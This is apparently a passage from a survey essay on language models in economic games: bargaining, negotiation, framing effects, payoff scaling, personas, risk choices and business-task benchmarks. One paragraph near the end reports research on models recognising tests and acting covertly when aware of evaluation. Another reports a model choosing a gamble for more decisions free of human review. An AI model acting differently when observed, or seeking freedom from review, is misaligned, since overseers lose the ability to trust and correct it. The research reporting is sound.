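The table compares what people and models earned, in points above or below Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role.

| | Bargaining | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as Alice | +6.6 | −26.6 | +20.5 |
| The 13 models as Alice | −6.9 to +1.4 | 0 to +4.0 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| People as Bob | −17.1 | −14.5 | +54.8 |
| The 13 models as Bob | −1.5 to +2.6 | 0 to +5.3 | 0 to +28.3 |

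In each of the six cases, people did either better than every model or worse than every model. People's negotiation results are so low that many must have traded at a loss. The gain available from trade averages about 14% of the stakes across GLEE's 16 pairs of values. Even if Gemini 1.5 Flash had captured all of it as the seller, a person earning 26.6 points less would have lost about 12% of the stakes per game. One possible reason is that sellers were told to earn as much money as they could for the product. A person could therefore count a $9,000 sale as a success, even if the product was worth $10,000 to them.

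The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They received $6 an hour plus a performance bonus that averaged another $6 an hour. The bonus averaged $3 an hour in games with $100 stakes and $9 an hour in games with $1 million stakes. One screen for a game about dividing $10,000 listed the average bonus as 15 cents. Shapira and colleagues paid $2,245 in total, or about 66 cents per participant, so people earned very little by haggling for longer.

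They excluded 1,247 of the 4,652 people who started a game, because these people failed to type a code word hidden in the instructions or to answer a question about the game afterwards. This removed many careless players, but it also means the results describe unusually attentive workers.

The human results also depend heavily on the opponent, since people played only against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their high scores in persuasion may partly reflect how that model buys and sells. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found a much smaller gap when 216 people and several models played the same multi-player trading game under identical conditions. People and models reached similar total gains within their groups, although the models traded more conservatively. Programs that calculated probabilities earned more than both people and models by making aggressive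 proposals, though the other players refused many of them.

### Did the first offer anchor people?

The correlation between a player's opening offer and its final payoff was 0.63 when a model made the first offer to a person, and 0.18 when a person made the first offer to a model. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which a first number pulls later judgements towards it. They conclude that models evaluate offers more rationally than people do.

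However, a high correlation can occur without anchoring. Suppose Alice opens by asking for 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% in different games. If Bob accepts every time, her payoff equals her first demand and the correlation is 1, even if her demand didn't affect what he considered fair. He may accept because a few more cents aren't worth another round to him. If he refuses every time and they later settle on unrelated terms, the correlation is about 0. The two figures may therefore mostly reflect how often people and models accept first offers.

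Patience could also produce a correlation, since patient players should both demand more and get more. If models adjusted their first offers to the discount factors more than people did, the correlation would be higher when models went first, regardless of who responded.

The comparison changes both players at once, so it can't show whether the opener or the responder caused the difference. GLEE includes about 2,500 bargaining games in which Gemini 1.5 Flash opened against a model. Using those games to calculate the same correlation would keep the opener fixed. A direct test of anchoring would have a model open with a randomly chosen demand of 60% or 80% and ask every responder what split they consider reasonable before they accept or refuse.

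In bargaining, anchoring could explain why people earned so little as Bob. But if models are hardly affected by first offers, it can't be the main reason people earned more than models as Alice.

### How an unused model can change the rules

The choice of models can also affect someone who sets the rules. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) reanalysed the GLEE data with an imaginary regulator who decides how long a game lasts, what the players know and whether they can send text. The regulator picks the rules that lead to the fairest or most efficient result, given that the players, Alice and Bob, will then choose their models in equilibrium.

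In the main example, a regulator wants fair bargaining and four models are available. A developer then releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under all the rules in the table, text is allowed and the game lasts 12 rounds.

| | Discount factors | Alice's model | Bob's model | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Hidden | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
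| After it, same rules | Hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| After it, new rules | Known | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would fall. The regulator therefore changes the rules, and neither player then uses the new model. But Alice now earns more than she did before its release, and Bob earns less. The reanalysis calls this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. Economists have long known that an extra option can leave people worse off, as when a new road slows everyone's journey. The reanalysis adds an estimate of how often this might happen with language models.

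For each type of game and each goal, the researchers took every set of at least two of the 13 models and tried adding each remaining model, which gave 53,079 releases. After 43% to 53% of these releases, the old rules were no longer the best for the regulator's goal. Many releases raised one player's payoff and lowered the other's. The Poisoned Apple effect accounted for 25% of these cases in bargaining and 13% in negotiation when the regulator wanted fairness, and for 18% in persuasion when it wanted efficiency.

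When the regulator could also ban one model, these rates rose to 41%, 23% and 36%. With eight sets of rules and five models, a regulator that can ban at most one model has 48 combinations instead of eight. Releasing a new model can change which combination is best even if the regulator does not ban that model.

These results come from average payoffs in simulated games, and the researchers present them as controlled evidence, not as something that has happened in a market. Some of the effect may also be noise. The reanalysis estimates a payoff for every pair of models under every set of rules, using about 25 bargaining games for each estimate. With GLEE's typical error for fairness, the standard error would be about 0.03, which is larger than the differences in the example (though it is probably smaller where nearly all splits are close to even). Random errors can change which rules look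 best, so it would help to know how often the effect appears in data with the same noise but no real differences between models.

The reanalysis scores a failed bargain as completely unfair, while GLEE scores it as completely fair.

### Structured offers

GLEE's players always stated their terms in a fixed format, even when they could add text. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested whether such a format is better than free dialogue. Two agents divided 100 units each of A and B. The first valued a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1, and the second valued them the other way round. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they earn 400 points in total. Splitting both goods in half earns 300, which is 75% efficient.

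The agents talked freely in one condition and made offers in a fixed format in another. In a third, a program also checked the offers and returned any that broke the rules. Each model played 30 games per condition.

| | Free dialogue | Structured offers | Structured and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: agreements | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: efficiency of agreements | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
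| Llama 4 Scout 17B: agreements | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B: efficiency of agreements | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free dialogue, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as if they had split everything in half. Structured offers helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades but barely changed the efficiency of Llama 3.1 8B's agreements. Some of the improvement may be due to the prompts, since the one for free dialogue did not suggest looking for such trades.

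The rise in agreements is partly a measurement error. The researchers read the three games that Llama 3.1 8B had supposedly failed and found that two had ended in clear agreements, which their program missed because of the wording. The true agreement rate was therefore about 97%. Avoiding such errors is still an advantage of structured offers, since a shop or payment system could misread a free-text deal in the same way. Both models are small, and the results don't show whether stronger models would benefit.

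### Does talking steady play?

Free text may also make play more predictable. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had four small models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. They described the game in six ways, such as a business deal or international relations, and ran 100 games for each combination. They then fitted a smooth curve to the average cooperation rates in the ten rounds and measured how much the averages differed from it.

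Messages significantly reduced this fluctuation in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and description, and didn't significantly increase it in any. The effect was largest for the two models that had fluctuated most. With a neutral description, Qwen 2.5 7B's typical deviation from the curve fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

A steady average doesn't always mean that play is predictable, however. The average would stay close to 50% if every player tossed a coin in every round, but it would jump up and down if all the players alternated between cooperating and defecting in step, even though anyone could predict their next move. Something like the second pattern seems to have occurred when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers. Without messages, Qwen and another model had very high fluctuation scores under most descriptions, even though every repetition was identical. Messages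 lowered the fluctuation in 11 of these 24 combinations, made no difference in another 11, and raised it in two where the game was described as a social situation.

The measure also ignores payoffs, so a pair that always defects counts as steady. Lorè and Heydari chose this deliberately, arguing that agents must be reliable before anyone can steer them towards better outcomes. In their network of 50 agents, some models were less steady when limited to one-word messages than when they could send no messages at all.

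### What current models have repeated

The best check on GLEE's findings about length and information comes from ten newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had copies of each model haggle over the price of one good in conversations of two, four or six messages, with the last message reserved for accepting or refusing. They told each agent to maximise its own gain. If the good costs the seller c and is worth v to the buyer, a sale at price p scores:

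4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)²

An even division of the gain scores 1, and a failed negotiation scores 0. For completed deals, the score matches GLEE's fairness formula for bargaining, applied to the seller's share of the gain. If c is $40 and v is $80, a price of $60 scores 1, while a price of $70 gives the seller three quarters of the gain and scores 0.75.

When both sides knew the cost and the value, longer conversations led to much more even deals. With two messages, completed deals had an average fairness score of 0.24 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.06 for GPT-6 Sol. With six, the averages were 0.92 and 0.83. GLEE found a far smaller effect on fairness in bargaining, but it never compared games this short.

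Game theory does not treat more even deals as more rational. Whoever starts also makes the last offer at all three lengths, so backward induction predicts that the starter takes almost the whole gain every time. With two messages, the starter did get most of the gain for several models. With six, Grok 4.7 stayed closest to the prediction. As a seller, it got 98.7% of the gain when it started and 17.4% when it responded. Its low evenness score, 0.17, therefore partly reflects playing close to equilibrium.

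The effect of information varied by model. With six messages, seven models scored higher overall and three scored lower when given the exact cost and value instead of a hint that a profitable deal existed. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57. GPT-5.1 also held out more often until the last possible offer, and often used it to demand more than before. Averaging over many models, as GLEE does, can hide such differences.

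Erdogan and colleagues also found that exact information can lower efficiency when traders don't talk. In sealed-bid markets with three buyers and three sellers, telling everyone the exact values and costs instead of just their order lowered Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency from 95% to 64%, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. Where GLEE's table and text disagree, this result supports the table, although a six-trader market is quite different from two-player bargaining.

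Conversation can partly make up for not knowing the other agent's values. In a game where agents exchanged two kinds of goods, going from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's efficiency by 31 points when agents knew only their own values, but by only 3 points when they also knew each other's.

GLEE's finding that results depend on the pairing of models also seems to hold. When different models haggled over a good with a large gain to share, exact information lowered the scores of all three pairs that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points, but raised the scores of the other three pairs. The choice of each model matters too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied bargaining in supply chains, found that more capable models created more joint value and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off.

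Srivastava and Aglan estimated the smallest share that their opponents would accept in the GLEE Competition's bargaining game. In one typical setting, it was about 28% for opponents whose money lost 20% of its value each round and 51% for opponents who lost nothing by waiting. Rubinstein's formula for a game with no last round gives 17% and 100%. More patient opponents therefore held out for more, as the formula predicts, but the difference was only about 28% as large as predicted.

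The opponents were also more willing to accept an even split than a slightly smaller share. When discount factors were hidden and the game had no stated end, they accepted 83% of opening offers of exactly half, but only 61% of offers of 48%. They cared much less about fairness in price negotiations. When Srivastava and Aglan's agent made a final counteroffer that left them almost none of the gain, they accepted 670 out of 738 times. One explanation is that half of a sum of money is an obvious fair share, while an opponent haggling over a price may not know how much the other side gains.

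The evidence that free text still harms persuasion is only indirect. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, sellers who recommended every product in games where buying blind was profitable made a sale in 84% of rounds with yes-or-no signals and 76% with free text. Buyers could learn nothing about quality from these recommendations in either case, so the result doesn't show whether text makes it harder to tell good products from bad.

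No one has repeated the comparison with people in the same form. People took part in the competition, but they met a changing mix of agents instead of one fixed model. Over 18 hours, the share of one agent's nearly even offers that the same named opponents accepted fell from 45% to 33%. A new comparison would have to randomly assign people and current models to the same opponents, and pay people enough to make a second offer worth their time.

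## What happens when the wording changes but the incentives do not

Adding rounds to a game, or revealing what the other player wants, changes the game, so it may be sensible to play differently. Rewording a game leaves its moves and payoffs the same, so a player who cares only about the stated payoffs should act as before, but many language models act differently. It is harder to say which of these changes in behavior are mistakes, because a new story can also give the player relevant information.

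### One payoff table, two stories

Suppose two traders each decide, without talking, whether to tell the other about a cheap supplier.

| | The other shares | The other keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| You share | $3 each | $0 for you, $5 for the other |
| You keep quiet | $5 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

The traders are rivals in one story and old friends in the other. Keeping quiet is a dominant strategy in both, since it earns a trader $2 more if the other trader shares and $1 more if they don't. A model told to care only about its own dollars should therefore keep quiet in both stories.

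Without that instruction, the friendship may be a good reason to share, since you may care enough about your friend's dollars to give up some of your own. Friends also usually meet again, so keeping quiet may hurt you later in ways the table doesn't include.

A story can also change how a player should expect others to act. This doesn't change the best choice for a selfish player with a dominant strategy, but it can in other games. Suppose you and another trader can each share information or keep quiet. Sharing gets you $10 if the other trader shares and $2 if not, while keeping quiet gets you $5 if the other trader shares and $3 if not. Sharing is better if the chance that the other trader shares is more than one in six. If you expect a rival to share 10% of the time and a friend 90%, you should keep quiet with the rival and share with the friend, even if you care only about money.

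*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) calls a model strategically robust if its choices stay the same when the prompt changes but the payoffs don't. It estimates that three models cooperated about 31 percentage points more in a story about sharing with friends than in one about business. The figure is rough because the paper reconstructed it from older published rates and did not run the models itself.

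Friendship between the players does not automatically justify cooperation either. In that paper's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 5 points each, while a lone defector gets 10 and leaves the other with 2. One defection raises the total from 10 to 12, so even a player who valued a friend's points as much as their own would defect if the friend cooperated. Cooperation in that case would need another explanation, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes.

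Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by stating the goal, saying that the players won't meet again, and asking the model what it expects the other player to do. They can also make changes that give a player no useful information. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls these changes "context-irrelevant" and points out that whether a change is irrelevant depends on the claim being tested.

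### Changing only the units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, like restating prices in cents instead of dollars. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma about two suspects under interrogation. If both players cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other 10. The prompt told each model to minimise its total penalty. The researchers then multiplied all the penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and had each of five models play copies of itself.

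| | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Each rate comes from 200 games. The highest of ten averages will exceed the lowest by chance even if scale has no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one, and for Claude only a few did.

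The models moved in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew. Averaging the five models reduces the gap to 15 points, smaller than the gap for three of them individually. People also respond to the size of the stakes in such games, but usually modestly, and mainly when the stakes are large compared with their income.

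Han and colleagues could not determine the cause. Most of the change occurred at small scales, and models may process decimals such as 0.02 differently from whole numbers. The story and the assigned persona also stayed the same while the penalties changed, so if they influenced a model's choices, it could be reasonable for those choices to vary with scale. But the prompt's instruction was to minimise penalties, so this is a weak justification for the change.

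Han and colleagues also ran the game in five languages. For every model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Guo and colleagues had already found that Chinese prompts changed some models' play in EconArena, but neither result isolates the effect of language. Han and colleagues' Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but then told the model to maximise its reward. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between scales within one language.

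### Personas

Each model in that experiment was also given a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, by 91 percentage points in Qwen's case. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more under the selfish one.

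One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that a "cooperative" suspect normally means one who helps the police. A model that reasonably read the ambiguous instruction this way would betray its partner. This reading would not explain why the effect changes with the size of the penalties.

Ye and colleagues presented a persona in the prompt in a plain version, a descriptive version and a table, while trying to keep its content the same. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98% with the plain version to 23% with the descriptive one. They ran 30 games per version with matching random seeds and estimated the true drop at between 62 and 88 percentage points.

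Against programmed opponents, the same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. When two copies play each other, one early defection can provoke another, so a small difference in behaviour can grow. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, changed less against its own copy than against the programmed opponents.

| Largest change in cooperation between two copies, in points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
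|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona presented differently | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Game described in neutral, moral or risk terms | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| History of play presented differently | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Presentation of the persona mattered far more than moral language for three of the four models. That is a worrying result for anyone who writes instructions for an agent, although it depends on the versions really having the same meaning. A descriptive passage can suggest more about a character than a plain statement does. (Gemini's changes in the last two rows could be due to chance.)

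Demographic details can also matter. Besides the effect of gender on GPT-4o, Jia and colleagues found that Gemma, an open model from Google, had a higher estimated level of strategic reasoning with a heterosexual persona than with other sexual orientations, although sexual orientation was irrelevant to the games.

### Stories with and without numbers

Research on how stories affect models' play goes back to the models of 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early experiment in which Lorè and Heydari presented games as situations such as diplomatic relations or a meeting with a casual friend. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story and showed little grasp of the underlying game.

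In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a language model turn one prisoner's dilemma into 100 stories for each combination of topic, setting and relationship between the players. They showed each story twice, swapping the labels A and B so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%, with a margin of error of about two points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B also cooperated most with allies.

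This could still be rational, because the stories implied the payoffs in words instead of stating them, and an ally's success is usually worth something to you. When the players were allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in real-world stories and 37% in imaginary ones. That gap is harder to defend as rational, but these were different stories, so the implied payoffs may have differed too.

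*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the same games: a story alone, the story with numerical payoffs, and the payoffs alone. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across 15 models and 490 prisoner's dilemmas told as stories, both players cooperated 47% of the time. When given only the payoffs, models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, about 91% of the time.

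Removing the story takes out people who could die in an arms race but are not players in the game. A minister should care about them, so cooperating more in the story can be reasonable. Adding numbers to the story leaves these people in, yet it also changed the models' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (a game where each side wants the other to back down, and both suffer badly if neither does), the best joint outcome became 10.6 points less common on average. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because the overall rate varied by only about 1.6 points when the researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios.

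If the numbers already include everything the minister cares about, as a defender could argue, the models were right to follow them. But then defection was also right in the original story, which was meant to imply the same ranking of outcomes. The models can't have responded correctly to both versions unless the original story left that ranking unclear.

Cobben and colleagues also shuffled the options in games where two players need to pick the same one. Success fell 10.5 points from 85%. Picking the first option is a good way to coordinate if both players see the same list, even though it looks like a superficial habit. It is a mistake only when a player has reason to think the other's list may be in a different order.

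### Steady answers to simple gambles

Some 2026 models barely respond to wording when they can calculate the answer to a question. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They looked for the sure amount at which each model stopped choosing the gamble. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would switch at about 10 tokens. They asked every question 50 times to measure random variation, then tried 37 rewordings, among other changes.

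| Variation in the switching point, in tokens | Same prompt repeated | Prompt reworded | Options reordered | Questions asked together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a standard deviation and the others are the largest differences between versions, leaving out the most extreme fifth of the rewordings. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the other models, but its figures show the opposite.)

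Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payout, which does not depend on the question's wording. Older OpenAI models came closer to the average when they wrote out their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. If this explanation is right, the steadiness may not carry over to games without a simple formula. Han and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026, mostly smaller ones, and found that the models played very inconsistently.

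A model can also be consistent because it ignores things that matter. In one version, the tokens belonged to a person, and the model had to estimate what that person would want. Opus 5 switched to a sure payment at 8 tokens for the person, compared with 9.1 for itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched at the same point in both cases. Since people tend to avoid risk, Opus 5 may have served the person better, even though the difference would lower its score on a simple consistency test.

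The payoff that researchers vary may not be something a model should want. Another question offered an AI system a choice between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and taking a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14 and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given a version with a sure 34, calculated that the gamble averaged 45 decisions and took it. Opus 5's choice would suggest extreme caution about risk if it wanted more autonomy, but it may not have regarded more autonomy as better.

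Raising the average payout of a gamble from $10 to $10 million also made two models more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8% of the average payout for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to 24%. Someone playing for $10 million has good reason to be careful. That defence doesn't work for the prisoner's dilemma, where backward induction leads to defection however strongly a player dislikes large penalties.

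### Disguising a famous game

Rewording can also help show whether a model works out a game or remembers it. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, used a disguise for tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Written in a grid, the numbers show why this is the same game:

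| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers in the grid do. In a harder version, the researchers added 5 to every number, which raised the winning total to 30. Six small and mid-sized models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent.

| | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, harder disguise | Reasoning that named tic-tac-toe, harder disguise |
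|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 79% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 78% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% | 26% |

The other three models did at least as well with this disguise as without it, so remembered positions from ordinary tic-tac-toe can't explain most of the models' play. But Rada and Lisý accept that the test does not cleanly separate reasoning from recall, because a model that recognises the game can use what it remembers. A model may also recognise the game without naming it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provides the best evidence for reasoning, since it played almost perfectly while naming the game in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries.

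The same dispute exists about social games. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that when models settle on a shared convention in a coordination game, nobody can distinguish this from the use of leaked training data. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the other side. In its prisoner's dilemma tournaments, models played unfamiliar opponents in matches of unknown length, so they could not have memorised the right sequence of moves. They also adjusted to patterns in an opponent's play.

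This rules out memorised matches, but a model could still be relying on memorised advice. For example, a model that remembers "copy your opponent's last move" can adjust to opponents it has never met. A model's play in GENSTRAT's invented card games is harder to explain by recall. Another good test would be to tell the familiar prisoner's dilemma story but change the payoffs so that cooperation is the dominant strategy. A model that recalled the famous answer would wrongly defect.

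### Stating a strategy and playing it

Models can also identify the right action and fail to take it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested this with a bandit task, where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. A common method scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for options the player has tried less. Suppose one option has averaged 0.6 over many tries and has a bonus of 0.1, while another has averaged 0.5 over two tries and has a bonus of 0.4. The method recommends the second, because its score is 0.9 and the first option's is 0.7.

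The prompt told Gemma 2 27B to calculate the scores and then act on them. Its reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it often still chose the wrong action. A player with this problem might keep choosing the option with the 0.6 average and never find out whether the other option is better.

*PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three options on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps, and in those steps it then chose the right option 41.6% of the time. Random choice would have been right a third of the time. A version trained to read research papers did somewhat better, at 50.3%.

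The gap can also appear between an agent's own notes and its moves. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), an agent had to trap a cat before it escaped the board. Its notes already included an instruction to contain the cat early, but the agent didn't follow it in time. In another game, the agent lost 11 to 25 even though its notes included rules about protecting corners and keeping moves available. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes such failures as broken links between observations, beliefs and actions.

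These results mostly come from small or older models. In GENSTRAT's tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played almost perfectly once they knew the opponent's strategy, so they had little trouble acting on what they knew. A correct explanation from a weaker model is still poor evidence that it will make the correct move.

### What text can and can't show

Most of these experiments are semantic-level tests, with no real stakes and no examination of the computation behind an answer. Money described in a prompt may not work as an incentive the way real money does. Leaving out the payment rule made little difference in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, but Qwen2.5-7B became much less consistent when the described stakes grew. In Mikaelson and colleagues' study, eight of nine models changed their choices when told that their tokens would determine something else, such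 as a person's earnings or the computing power available to an AI. Of the 20 changes too large to be noise, 18 were towards caution, though nobody knows whether the models treated the described stakes as real.

The best reply is that deployed models also act through text. A shopping agent reads prices, writes orders and spends someone else's money, so a test with described stakes may resemble its work more closely than it resembles an experiment on paid volunteers. This is a good argument for tests whose prompts look like the agent's actual work, but a weaker one for tests that use a bare payoff table, since few customers will ever send one.

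Textbook games raise a different problem, because a model may repeat the textbook's answer without working it out. The high rate of defection in GT-HarmBench's bare payoff tables is consistent with either repetition or correct reasoning. But recognizing the game doesn't determine what a model will choose. Robinson and Burden's models often wrote that a story was a prisoner's dilemma, and their choices varied as much in those stories as in the others. For a customer, remembering the right answer is as good as working it out if the situation matches the textbook game.

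It's also unclear whose preferences a test measures. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, point out that an agent's choices reflect both its developer's decisions and what it infers about the user from the prompt and other clues. They also note that models follow assigned personas inconsistently. If one line about character can change cooperation by 91 points, it is misleading to call a cooperation rate a trait of the model, because the rate describes the model together with its prompt.

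One can answer that an agent should work this way, since it is supposed to take its preferences from the customer's instructions. The customer needs to know how the model behaves with those instructions, whatever it would prefer without them. I think this is right, but it makes the results on presentation more serious, because the agent should negotiate the same way whether the customer describes their wishes in a list or a paragraph.

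Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence. Leading models can distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use well above chance. In one study, adding or removing written reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but another study found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Cobben and colleagues used a model to search the reasoning of ten models for suspicions of being tested, and found them in 0.34% of cases, with no model above 2%.

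That is reassuring only about suspicions that a model writes down. A model's knowledge of how tests work may affect its behaviour without appearing in the text. In most economic games, though, the model has little to detect, because the prompt openly presents the task as a game. It remains uncertain whether a model that plays carefully for points would be equally careful with a customer's money.

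A model's explanation may not describe how it made its choice. Cobben and colleagues found that reasoning about maximising payoffs was 27 points more common when the outcome was bad for the group. This shows that the reasoning is correlated with the choices, but not that it produced them. Mikaelson and colleagues express the same doubt about their own examples.

Scores based on moves don't depend on the model's explanation, but the explanation can still be useful as a prediction to test. Opus 5 chose a certain return of 6% a year for a teachers' pension fund over an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Its explanation was that a shortfall would harm retired teachers who could not make up the loss. If that was the reason, it should be more likely to take the gamble when the same money belongs to a wealthy investor who can afford to lose some of it. Researchers can check this without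 seeing inside the model.

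## Business tasks and agents trading outside the benchmarks

In most of the games described so far, the prompt states the payoffs and play ends within a few moves. A purchasing agent has to find out for itself which suppliers are good, remember what it has tried, and work with the stock it ordered last month. A model that plays short games well may still be bad at purchasing.

### Learning on the job

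*EconEvals* tests these skills with three simplified business tasks. Each task lasts up to 100 periods, and the agent makes one decision per period and then gets feedback. It starts every period with an empty conversation, so it has to use tools to look up earlier results and read the notes it left for itself.

- In procurement, the agent buys equipment within a budget and tries to support as many workers as possible. It knows the prices but not how useful each product is.
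- In scheduling, it assigns workers to tasks without knowing who suits what. After each attempt it learns of a few "problems", each a worker and a task that would both do better with each other than with their current match.
- In pricing, it sets prices while customers' sensitivity to price drifts or cycles in a pattern it has to discover.

The procurement task rewards balance between kinds of equipment. If there were two kinds, the number of workers supported would be the square root of the product of their useful amounts. Amounts of 8 and 2 would support four workers, 5 and 5 would support five, and 10 and 0 would support none.

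A program generates the tasks, so researchers can make them larger when models get too good at them. The easiest procurement task has 12 products and the hardest has 100. The table shows average scores on the hardest level, from the February 2026 version. A perfect score is 100.

| | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
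| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |

Newer models generally scored higher, by about 41 points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. These trends are based on only eight models and have exceptions. For example, GPT-5 did no better at pricing than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was ten months older. Part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 may be due to their reasoning settings, which were high for Gemini 3 Pro and medium for GPT-5.

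On the hardest level of the scheduling task, a simple rule averaged 76, better than six of the eight models. The rule picks one of the reported problems at random and fixes it by giving the worker the task involved, without inferring anyone's preferences.

The agents' moves and notes help explain the differences. In the easiest pricing task, which has one product, Gemini 3 Pro estimated how fast the market was changing and stayed close to the best price in 10 of 12 runs. GPT-5 mostly tried prices near its last one and adapted much less well. In scheduling, weaker models more often submitted assignments with problems they had already been told about, a mistake they could not make in a game that fits in one prompt.

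The scores also mean something different from scores on a written test. Someone who gets 70% of exam questions right may be a useful adviser, but an agent that scores 70 in procurement supports 30% fewer workers than the budget allows. In a business with thin margins, an agent might be worth using only if it scored above 90 or 95.

### Trade-offs with no right answer

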